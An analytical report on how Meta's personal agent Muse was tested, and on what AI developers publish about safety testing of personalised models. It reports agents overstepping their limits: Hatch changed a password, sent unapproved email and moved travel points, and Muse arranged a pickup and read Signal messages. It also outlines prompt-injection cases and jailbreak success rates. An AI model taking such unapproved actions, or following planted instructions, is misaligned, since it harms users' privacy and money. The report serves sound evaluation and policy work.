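OpenAI used different sets of actions to measure Auto-review's security and how often it blocked real work. For security, OpenAI altered records of employees' work with dots to create 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, then counted how many Auto-review rejected. For blocked work, it replayed 5,000 unaltered requests. Some of those blocks may have been justified, so the denial rate is not the same as the rate of mistakes.

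Meta ran its July injection tests without any defences outside the model, so the results don't show how much protection the recommended limits add or how many harmless tasks they prevent. Testers could measure both by running the same tasks with and without each limit. If the limit is user approval, they would also need to count how often the assistant asks for it, because a user who has to approve 50 emails a day may start approving them without reading.

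## What did testing catch and miss in Meta's personal agent Muse?

Meta built permission limits and user approval into Muse, the personal agent it launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can send email, book travel, fill in web forms, buy things and negotiate with strangers, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also remembers details the user mentioned only once and makes unprompted suggestions. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. At launch Muse was for adults only, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*.

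The agent runs on Muse Spark. Meta had released version 1.3 of the model six days earlier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta's April and July scores for privacy and prompt injection therefore come from older versions, and don't measure the safety system Meta built around the agent.

### What employees found when Muse was still Hatch

Meta's staff began using the agent in early 2026, under the name Hatch. In July, the company opened it to employees outside its superintelligence lab, according to an internal memo described in Shopifreaks' *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (2026). In the memo, Meta told them that Hatch would ask before doing anything sensitive.

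It didn't always ask. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* covered the work to make the agent safe for release, and Shopifreaks' *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026) lists the failures it reported:

- Hatch changed the password on an employee's health-tracking account by itself.
- It sent an email without checking first, although the employee had told it to check.
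- Instead of booking a hotel, it moved a tester's Chase Travel points into a Hyatt account.
- It steered another tester to a scam site.
- It revealed a password to Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, who got it simply by emailing the account that Hatch could read.

A person familiar with the work said that all of these incidents happened before Meta added its current safety layer, which stops the agent and asks the user before it sends mail, opens a browser or connects to a network. The failure rate can't be calculated without a count of the tasks that went well, but the incidents show that the trial caught serious problems while Meta could still change the design.

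The trial also had gaps. Meta encouraged employees to try Hatch but didn't require it, and WIRED reported that some were reluctant to connect their personal email and calendars. They worried about their privacy and about the agent ruining something important. An earlier Meta project had recorded employees' keystrokes to train AI systems, and WIRED's sources said this had reduced trust in the company's AI tools. Other employees happily used Hatch to book personal appointments. Meta declined to comment on the trial.

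Because some people held back, Meta had fewer private accounts to learn from. Those people may also have been the most likely to notice a privacy fault.

### How the safety system works

Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, in Meta's data centres. The machine holds a browser, the user's files and data from connected accounts. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta divided this machine in two because it assumed an attacker might already be influencing the agent.

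The agent and its tools run in what Meta calls the runtime cell, which has its own file system and limited access to the rest of the machine. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The safety services run outside the cell, where the agent can't change them. One of these services uses separate models to check the text going to and from the main model for prompt injections and the kinds of catastrophic risk that Meta's framework covers.

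Another service, Sentinel, controls what leaves the machine. Suppose a hotel's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, and the model follows it:

1. The agent writes the message and tries to send it.
2. Sentinel checks whether the user or the system has already given permission for this kind of action.
3. If so, the message goes out. If not, Sentinel asks the user.
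4. The message leaves only if the user approves.

David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, told WIRED that the approval request goes straight to the user without passing through the model. Otherwise, a hijacked model could describe the forwarded mail as a routine reply. An attack could still succeed at the second step if the user had given Muse broad permission to send email.

Meta also hides passwords and payment details from the model. Muse can still log in to websites with stored passwords, and it can pay with single-use card numbers. Users choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send messages. Meta says users can see a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

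These measures would prevent some of the Hatch failures more reliably than others. A compulsory check before sending mail would have caught the unapproved email. A model that never sees a stored password can't give it to someone who asks for it, although it could still read a password in an old email. The travel points are harder to protect. A user who wants a hotel would probably let Muse open the Chase Travel site, and Muse could then make the wrong transfer unless Sentinel required a second approval. Approval is weakest against the scam site, because a user who doesn't recognise the scam may approve it.

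Singleton said that Meta could technically look at users' Muse data, but that company policy forbids it. Meta planned to introduce a "Confidential VM" later in 2026, with a key that only the user holds. Marlinspike is working on it with Meta, and chosen security firms will be able to inspect its code.

### Red teams and bug bounties

Besides the employee trial, Meta had human and automated red teams attack Muse before launch. It also ran a private bug bounty, in which security researchers tried to break into the agent and Meta fixed problems they found. It opened the bounty to everyone on launch day. The programme pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

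Sheasha wrote that giving an agent their inboxes, calendars and a command line had not "always work[ed] out as planned", and that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta expected the safety system to make these mistakes rarer and less damaging. In April, Meta had acknowledged that the first Muse Spark was susceptible to adaptive attacks when it worked as an agent, so it made sense not to rely on the model alone.

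A bounty attracts people who are good at attacking software, so it is less likely to catch an agent misunderstanding its user. Most of the failures people reported after launch involved no attacker.

### The first weeks in public

Within days, a user named Matt Robb asked Muse to handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, but Robb didn't realise anyone was coming. Sood's account in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) is based on screenshots Robb posted. Meta said it was investigating.

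When Sood wrote, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission it already had. If it exceeded them, Sentinel failed. If Robb had earlier allowed Muse to deal with buyers, Sentinel may have worked as Meta intended, and the permission was broader than he understood. A privacy test such as CIMemories might not have counted sharing the address as a violation, since a buyer collecting something needs to know where to go. The problem was that the seller didn't know about the visit.

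*Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in October Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse chats after researchers opened 6,800 shared conversations, including some with internal company documents. The cause was the web addresses of the shared chats, not the model. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that each shared chat had its own hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a site, made up of a descriptive title and a random identifier.

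A random identifier usually protects a page because nobody can guess it. But hostnames can appear in searchable records of the domain name system, the internet's address book, so the researchers could look the identifiers up. The titles could also reveal what a chat was about without anyone opening it. An earlier Meta AI bug had exposed prompts through easily guessed numbers, but making the identifiers random would not have been enough here.

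The following month, *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reported that Muse had sent sexual messages while playing real people. A user called Vanniall tested whether Muse would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries, and it encouraged her to continue. The safeguards could therefore fail in a conversation with no technical trick, though one user's experiment can't show how often this happens.

### How Muse read messages from Signal

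The most detailed account of Muse's failures is a Reuters article, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). It is based on more than two dozen posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions Muse had taken since launch. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds the agent.

One employee wrote that Muse, on her personal phone, had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and she said she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that on Android phones, Muse's permission to read notifications was on by default. He had found this after getting unexpected messages about apps he hadn't connected.

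To check whether Muse could do this, Reuters ran tests with Signal's own staff and with researchers from AI Now, a non-profit concerned with how AI affects society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device:

| Device | Result | How Muse got the text |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages | Through its access to notifications |
| Apple laptop | Muse read the messages | Through screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities |
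| iPhone | The phone blocked the request | |

On Android and the laptop, Muse used permissions from its initial setup rather than its Connector tool, which lets users choose the apps it can reach. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that Muse didn't break Signal's encryption. It read messages on the recipient's device, where they have to be readable.

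The tests confirm that Muse could reach the messages, but they don't fully reproduce what the employee described. The testers asked Muse to read Signal, whereas she said Muse had brought up her sister's message unprompted. Her colleague's similar experience makes her account more believable.

Meta and its employees disagree about whether users had given permission. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said Muse can enter other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant. According to *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), Meta added that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must agree and then confirm the choice on a settings screen. This contradicts the colleague who found access on by default. Meta also said employees have different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain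 the discrepancy.

Even a user who did agree might not have expected this, because people who let an app see their notifications may not realise that these can expose private chats, especially if the app has a separate screen for choosing which services to connect. Meta had promised that people could choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, but on Android and the laptop those choices didn't cover every way Muse could get the user's messages.

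The same week, Apple changed the Mac's operating system to give people more control over agents. A columnist at *Inc.* had also accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. JPMorgan Chase won't let agents use customers' accounts at all, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site.

### Were the strange bank balances real?

Muse regularly messaged another employee about the weather and tides for fishing. In November, one of these messages also included a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He wrote that he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared that he was seeing someone else's information.

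Colleagues reported messages about childcare they hadn't requested, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. After a conversation about collecting a coffee table, one colleague raised the possibility of a "cross-account context leak", in which text from one user's account reaches another's.

Speaking for Meta, Roberts said instead that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. A member of Meta's superintelligence team traced the hallucinations to built-in prompts that get Muse to contact users between sessions. He wrote that the results tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and that some users had received made-up Bitcoin balances.

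This is plausible, because a prompt that asks for a useful message when there is nothing to report could lead the model to invent something. The precision of the balances is not evidence that they were real, since a language model can produce an exact sum as easily as a round one.

But the explanation comes from Meta, and Roberts said "many", not all. Ma writes that the messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but Paul says that Reuters could not establish whether Muse had shown people other users' data or made the data up.

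Separate virtual machines make a mix-up less likely but don't rule it out, because Muse has to send some text from the user's machine to the main model, and a fault in that shared part of the system could send a reply to the wrong person. Meta could settle the fishing case by examining the text the model received just before it wrote the message. If that text included the two balances, Meta could trace where in the system they came from; otherwise, the model invented them.

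### Which tests could have caught these failures?

Before launch, Meta could have run a test for each reported failure. Most of these tests require the deployed system, and some require a real phone or a person acting as the user.

| Failure | Test before release | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller didn't know a buyer was coming | Volunteers sell something through Muse, then say what they think they have agreed to | Good |
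| Outsiders could find shared chats | Security staff share a chat and search public address records for it | Good |
| Sexual role play as real people | A simulated user keeps pushing a role play over many messages | Good |
| Muse read Signal messages | Testers connect no apps, send a Signal message with an invented phrase and ask Muse about it | Good on each type of device tested |
| Invented balances and orders | Testers trigger Muse's unprompted messages on blank accounts | Good, unless the fault is rare |
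| Another user's data, if this happened | Testers plant invented phrases in many accounts and search for them in the others | Poor if the fault is rare |

The blank account is a version of the stateless baseline. If Muse has no data about a user, any bank balance it mentions must be an error, so a program can search for such claims without a human grader. Meta would then need to repeat the test on accounts with some history, since a few true facts might lead the model to make up others.

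Testing Signal with the phone's owner present would reveal more than only checking whether Muse can read the message. Before the test, testers could ask the owner which apps they expect Muse to see. Any difference between the owner's answer and what Muse can read would show the problem, even if every permission screen worked as designed. Testers could use the same method for the sale, where the user's understanding also matters as much as the software's behaviour.

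Mixing up accounts is the hardest failure to find in advance, because it may happen only under heavy use. Suppose that such a fault affects one user in 100,000 each day. If 5,000 employees used Muse daily for a month, they would have 150,000 chances to see it, and there would still be about a 22% chance that none of them did. With 2.5 million daily users, it would affect 25 people a day. (Muse passed 10 million downloads by mid-November, and about a quarter of the people with accounts returned each day.)

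Even an employee who saw the fault might dismiss it as another hallucination, so hallucinations can hide real leaks from testers. Removing them from the unprompted messages would make it much easier to tell whether a strange bank balance was a leak.

The employee trial continued after launch and caught many of these problems, but by then the public was using Muse too. Meta says that employee testing is central to developing its products and helps it add privacy safeguards. For the trial to protect the public, employees also need to use the version that the public will get. Otherwise, they could miss faults in that version while finding faults in staff-only features that may harm nobody else.

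Muse Wonder, the model that Meta introduced in October and planned to use in the agent, could help with cases like the seller's address if its privacy training works. It wouldn't have protected the shared chats, whose addresses were already in public records, and it might do little about invented balances, since a made-up number isn't anyone's private information. Meta would need to run the tests in the table on the new model to find out whether it fixes any of these failures.

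### People who don't use Muse

Muse also collects information about people who never agreed to use it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed the agent's memory of friends, family and contacts. In an example from Meta's launch post, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations, and those restrictions can reveal an illness or a religion.

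Meta describes controls that let the user disconnect an account, tell Muse to forget something or refuse to let Meta train on her conversations. Her friends don't have these controls and may not know that Muse has stored anything about them. The same was true of the Meta employee's sister, who had no say in whether Muse read her Signal message, whatever the employee had agreed to on her own phone. The planned Confidential VM would prevent Meta from reading what Muse stores about other people, but Muse would still have this information and could pass it on.

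Contextual integrity also applies to facts Muse stores about a user's friends. A guest who tells her host about a peanut allergy expects the host to tell the cook, but probably not the other guests. Testers could have Muse plan several dinners for a simulated host whose six friends have each mentioned something private. They would count the facts Muse stores about each friend, check who receives them, and then tell it to forget one friend completely. When Muse later writes an invitation, they could check whether it still uses anything about that friend, perhaps from a guest list or calendar note that the deletion missed.

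Meta could avoid much of this by letting Muse save health information only about the user. That would protect the guest's privacy, but Muse might then include peanuts in the next menu despite the guest's allergy.

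## What do developers publish about this testing, and what do they leave out?

Developers publish far more about whether a model could help someone build a weapon than about how it treats a user whose history it has stored. Even Meta, which gave personalisation as a reason for stronger safety work, has published little about testing personalised models.

### What Meta's April post covers

Meta began its post of 8 April 2026 by writing that reliability, security and user protections matter more as AI becomes "more personalized", but it didn't mention personalisation again in the post. In the rest of the post, Meta introduces its new framework and its safety report on Muse Spark, and explains that it now trains its models on the reasons behind its safety rules as well as on the rules. Meta tested Muse Spark on "thousands of scenarios", but it doesn't describe a test in which the same request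 comes from users with different profiles.

One news summary, *Meta Details How It Scales Safety Testing for More Capable AI*, wrongly presents Meta's central argument as being that a model that adapts to each user is "harder to test exhaustively" than one that treats everyone the same. The argument is sound, because every extra fact about a user multiplies the possible cases, but Meta doesn't make it in the post. The closest Meta comes is "no evaluation is exhaustive", which it gives as its reason for monitoring live conversations and which would be just as true of a model with no memory.

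The post is also more positive than the report it introduces. In the post, Meta writes that the results show strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. In the full report, Meta acknowledges that Muse Spark is vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker changes tactics after each refusal. When another model attacked it this way over several messages, the attack succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

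### What the full report adds

Meta dated the report 28 April, 20 days after the post and after Muse Spark had launched, so anyone reading that version was reviewing a release decision Meta had already made. But Meta had already described the report in the present tense in the post, so the date may be that of a revision.

The report still contains much more information than the post. Meta gives competitors' scores and 95% confidence intervals for most tests, and it includes results that make Muse Spark look bad, such as its privacy and sycophancy scores. Meta had promised in the post to share where its evaluations "fell short", and these scores at least show shortcomings in the model.

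Results are harder to compare from one report to the next. In July, Meta reported that jailbreaks in the test succeeded 0.5% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1 and 25.2% of the time against the original Muse Spark. In April, it had reported 44.6% for the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also fell between the two reports, from 81.7% to 51.0%, so Meta probably changed the test or reported a different stage of it. July's 25.2% is therefore a fairer starting point for measuring the improvement than April's 44.6%, which would overstate it.

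### The missing violation rates

Meta gives no numbers for its tests of ordinary content safety, the main tests it ran on the finished product. It says only that Meta AI's violation rates were below its internal limits, which it does not publish.

A reader can't tell a very safe assistant from one that barely passed. If the limit for self-harm were 5%, the report would contain the same sentence whether the violation rate was 0.1% or 4.9%. Meta sets its limits partly by looking at competing assistants, so a limit could be lenient if all of them handled that category badly.

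The number of test prompts also matters, because Meta uses statistical tests to decide whether a difference between its assistant and a competitor is real or could be due to chance. Suppose testers send 500 prompts to each, and Meta AI breaks the rules in 4% of its answers while the competitor does so in 2%. The gap would have to be about 2.1 percentage points to be statistically significant, so Meta AI could fail twice as often and still count as no different from the competitor. Meta also corrects for making many comparisons at once, which makes the required gap larger.

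OpenAI has published a forecast of how often GPT-5.6 would break the company's harassment policy, and Anthropic publishes the share of harmful requests that its models answer safely. Neither figure shows how much a user's stored history changes the rate. But a developer that publishes a rate can later publish the same rate with memory switched on, and readers can compare the two.

In July, Meta published less on this subject. The contents list of the Muse Spark 1.1 report has no chapter on content safety or contextual privacy. It has new sections on the model's preferences among experiences and on interviews in which the model gave feedback about its own training. Meta centred the report on the version for outside developers, which may explain why it left out tests of the Meta AI product.

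### How the four developers compare

The table compares one recent document from each developer on the same questions. It uses OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and Woodward's launch announcement for Google's Personal Intelligence, chosen because it deals directly with a personalised product. "Not stated" means that the developer's summary and main descriptions of the tests don't give the answer. The developer may still have run the test.

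| Question | Meta: Muse Spark 1.1, July | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, September | Google: Personal Intelligence | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was memory on? | Not stated | For one safeguard that links warning signs between conversations; otherwise not stated | Yes, in the beta | Not stated |
| How many user profiles? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
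| Bare model or product? | Both | Both | Product | Agent tests left out the product's extra safeguards; otherwise not stated |
| Sample sizes? | Yes, in an appendix | For some tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Thresholds? | For catastrophic risks | For catastrophic risks | Not stated | For catastrophic risks |
| Failures? | Yes, with rates | Yes, with rates | Examples only | Yes, including areas that got worse |
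| Outside testers? | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute | Not stated | Yes, not named in the summary |
| Repeated after an update? | Many of April's tests, but not contextual privacy | Many, on updated GPT-6 models in October | Not stated | Compared with Claude Opus 5 |

None of the four documents gives the number of user profiles used in testing. Meta's April report does for its privacy test, in which the model received ten invented profiles.

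Google's column has the clearest "yes" for memory but the fewest numbers. Woodward gave examples of known faults but did not say how often they occur. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro drew a similar complaint.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cards contain many more results, mostly from tests in which the model has no history with the user. Anthropic discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 got worse at handling requests about tracking and surveillance in long conversations, and that as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results show only how the model behaves by itself. A customer with connected accounts would also need to know what the safeguards catch.

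Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, explained that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic already has to track how one model behaves in two settings, and a developer could report results with memory on and off in much the same way.

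### Updates and features outside the main card

OpenAI often publishes new results when it updates a model. Its card for updated versions of two models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), came out on 7 October. The contents list repeats many headings from the Astra card, including those on users under 18, prompt injection, and mental health conversations with simulated users, and adds one for a test called MentalHealthBench.

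Developers publish less about memory. The recent entries in *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's public list of system cards, include cards for an image generator and a live voice product but none for ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI covered in a post in June. OpenAI has written a safety document about one product feature, the image generator, so it could write one about memory too.

Readers have to combine several documents to learn how OpenAI tests personalisation. The model card covers Astra, the June post covers memory, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) covers its always-on agents. Most of that last post's headings are about protections, such as secure sign-ins, users' own rules and a separate check before an agent acts. Even together, the three documents wouldn't show how a year of memories affects an agent's decisions, because each covers one part of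 the system.

### What outside testers look at

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model in several configurations, including one with OpenAI's outer biological filters switched off. In that configuration, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

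The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so a test of the product alone would have missed the weakness. SecureBio found it by changing one layer of the system at a time. An outside tester could look for personalisation faults in the same way, by giving one model the same requests with an empty memory, with a short history and with a long one.

SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access and delivering its final report, which is too little time to watch a model's memory of a real user build up over months. To test memory in that time, testers would have to load prepared histories, and the developer would have to give them access to the memory system as well as the model.

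Most of the outside work that developers describe concerns dangers to the public or a model's willingness to deceive people. Anthropic reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined its Mythos 5.1 generation. The next generation's card also includes a METR report on the model's capabilities, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Gray Swan's injection tests come closer to personalisation, since a successful attack can expose a user's private data. But they measure whether outsiders can hijack the model, not whether it handles its user's history sensibly.

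### What the law requires developers to publish

Part of this emphasis comes from legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially modified model of this kind, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

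SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property losses. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

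The harm from an assistant forgetting one user's peanut allergy or reading a user's Signal messages would fall far below that threshold. An attack on many personal agents at once might reach it. If one planted email made slightly more than a million agents each send a thief $1,000, the losses would exceed $1 billion, and the law's reference to theft without human oversight might apply. Developers that had identified this risk would then have a legal reason to publish a summary of it.

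New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, so it also focuses on catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, where California normally allows 15 days. These reports go to officials, so users may not learn what happened.

The European Union's rules come closer to addressing personalisation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can show this in another way.

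Signatories to the Code assess four named risks for the most advanced models. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control also appear in the developers' own frameworks. The fourth risk is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, including through personalised targeting. A serious test of this would need user profiles, because testers would have to check whether a model becomes more persuasive when given information about the person it is addressing.

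Flattering one user about a bad business plan would not qualify, because the Code addresses large-scale strategic influence. Signatories must also consider other possible risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so a memory fault that exposed millions of people's medical details might count. The developer is the first to judge whether such a risk is "systemic".

Even then, the public might see little of the evidence. Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish a shorter version only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove material that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets.

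Other laws cover some of the remaining harms without requiring developers to publish test results. European data protection law requires companies to assess in advance any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, but they can keep the assessment private. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but not how often that procedure fails.

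### Do safety reports concentrate on the wrong risks?

Critics of the current reports can point to how developers divide their attention. Meta limits its framework to catastrophic outcomes. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, pages 43 to 70 cover whether people can detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model, while pages 7 to 12 cover safe answers in chat, including answers to teenagers. None of the headings in the card's first nine chapters mentions memory or personalisation.

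The reports can also be precise about catastrophic risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". It said recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The developers publish no comparable running estimate of the risk that an assistant will misuse what it remembers, so users can't tell whether that risk is rising or falling.

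Outsiders have often found these faults. Common Sense Media exposed how Meta AI used its memories of teenage users, and academic researchers showed that a harmless user history can lead a model to accept a harmful request. Neither problem requires a powerful new ability, so a report organised around dangerous abilities could easily miss both.

Page counts are a weak measure of effort, though, because a difficult subject may need more explanation and a short section can summarise a large test. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, makes the related point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of what a card has to include in case something goes wrong will "look exactly the way you would expect".

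The developers also have a reasonable argument for demanding the strongest evidence before release where the harm would be irreversible, as with a pandemic. They can correct a bad restaurant suggestion the next day by updating the model. Meta adds that it reviews other harms through separate company processes.

The argument works less well for the most serious personal harms. A developer can update the model after an allergic reaction or a suicide, but not in time to help that user. Someone whose employer has read her diagnosis can't take the information back. Separate internal reviews may well catch such problems, but outsiders can't judge reviews whose results stay inside the company.

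Developers do publish tests of how well their models protect ordinary users. Meta tests sycophancy and false refusals, OpenAI has six areas of tests for teenagers, and Anthropic reports on users' wellbeing. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra also includes cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. However, the reports mostly lack the same tests repeated for users with different stored histories.

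### Are the reasons for withholding details convincing?

Meta gives security as its reason for not describing all its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. If Meta explained exactly which behaviour triggers an investigation, attackers could learn to stop just short of it. The same reasoning applies to the filters that protect a user's memory, since a thief who knew how they worked could plant an email written to get past them.

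Security is a much weaker reason for withholding failure rates. An attacker who learns that an attack succeeds 5% of the time still doesn't know how to carry it out, and Meta publishes many such rates. Very detailed figures could reveal the weakest category or language, but Meta could combine categories or wait until it had fixed the problem. Knowing the number of user profiles in a test probably wouldn't help an attacker.

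Under SB 53, a developer may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The law doesn't require this for personalisation tests, but developers could do the same there so that readers would at least know a result exists.

Publishing test questions can also contaminate results, because the questions may end up in training data and a model can then score well by remembering the answers. Meta found signs of this in a test of machine-learning skill based on past competitions, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall some of the winning solutions. Remarks by Muse Spark that it might be in a test were also far more common on public tests than on Meta's private ones. Meta therefore has good reason to keep its content-safety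 prompts private and out of training data.

This justifies hiding the questions but not the scores. Gray Swan keeps its attacks private but lets Meta publish the success rates. A developer could likewise keep its invented user profiles private but publish how many there were, what kinds of people they described and how often the model failed. It could also release a few retired profiles so that readers could judge whether the test was realistic.

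Meta says it left out violation rates because the industry has no agreed practices for testing categories such as self-harm, and because companies have different content rules. Comparing companies' rates directly could indeed mislead. If one company counts fasting advice without a health warning as a violation and another doesn't, the stricter company may report a higher rate even though its model gives safer answers.

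The lack of a common standard is a good reason not to rank companies by their violation rates. But Meta could still publish its own rate with the rule it used, then repeat the test on the next model. Readers could then see whether Meta AI had improved by Meta's own standard. Meta already does this for sycophancy, using its own definition and test.

However, publishing test results can put a company at a disadvantage. Meta's April score for misplaced private facts looks alarming next to a competitor that has published no score, although the competitor might have done worse on the same test. Shared rules would reduce this problem by making every developer answer the same questions. Until then, treating a missing score as a good one would reward the companies that publish least.

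In April, Meta promised to publish additional reports if it used Muse Spark in "substantially different contexts", and to include relevant incidents and monitoring results from trials before release in future reports. The governance section of the July report mentions a trial of Muse Spark 1.1 with a small group of outside users, but it doesn't describe any incidents or monitoring results.

The agent Muse is a clear case for both commitments. It can send email and spend a user's money, which Meta AI couldn't do in April. Employees found serious faults in it before release, and the public learned about several of them from The Information. A report that met both commitments would include the faults found in the employee trial, and results for the agent as well as for the model inside it.
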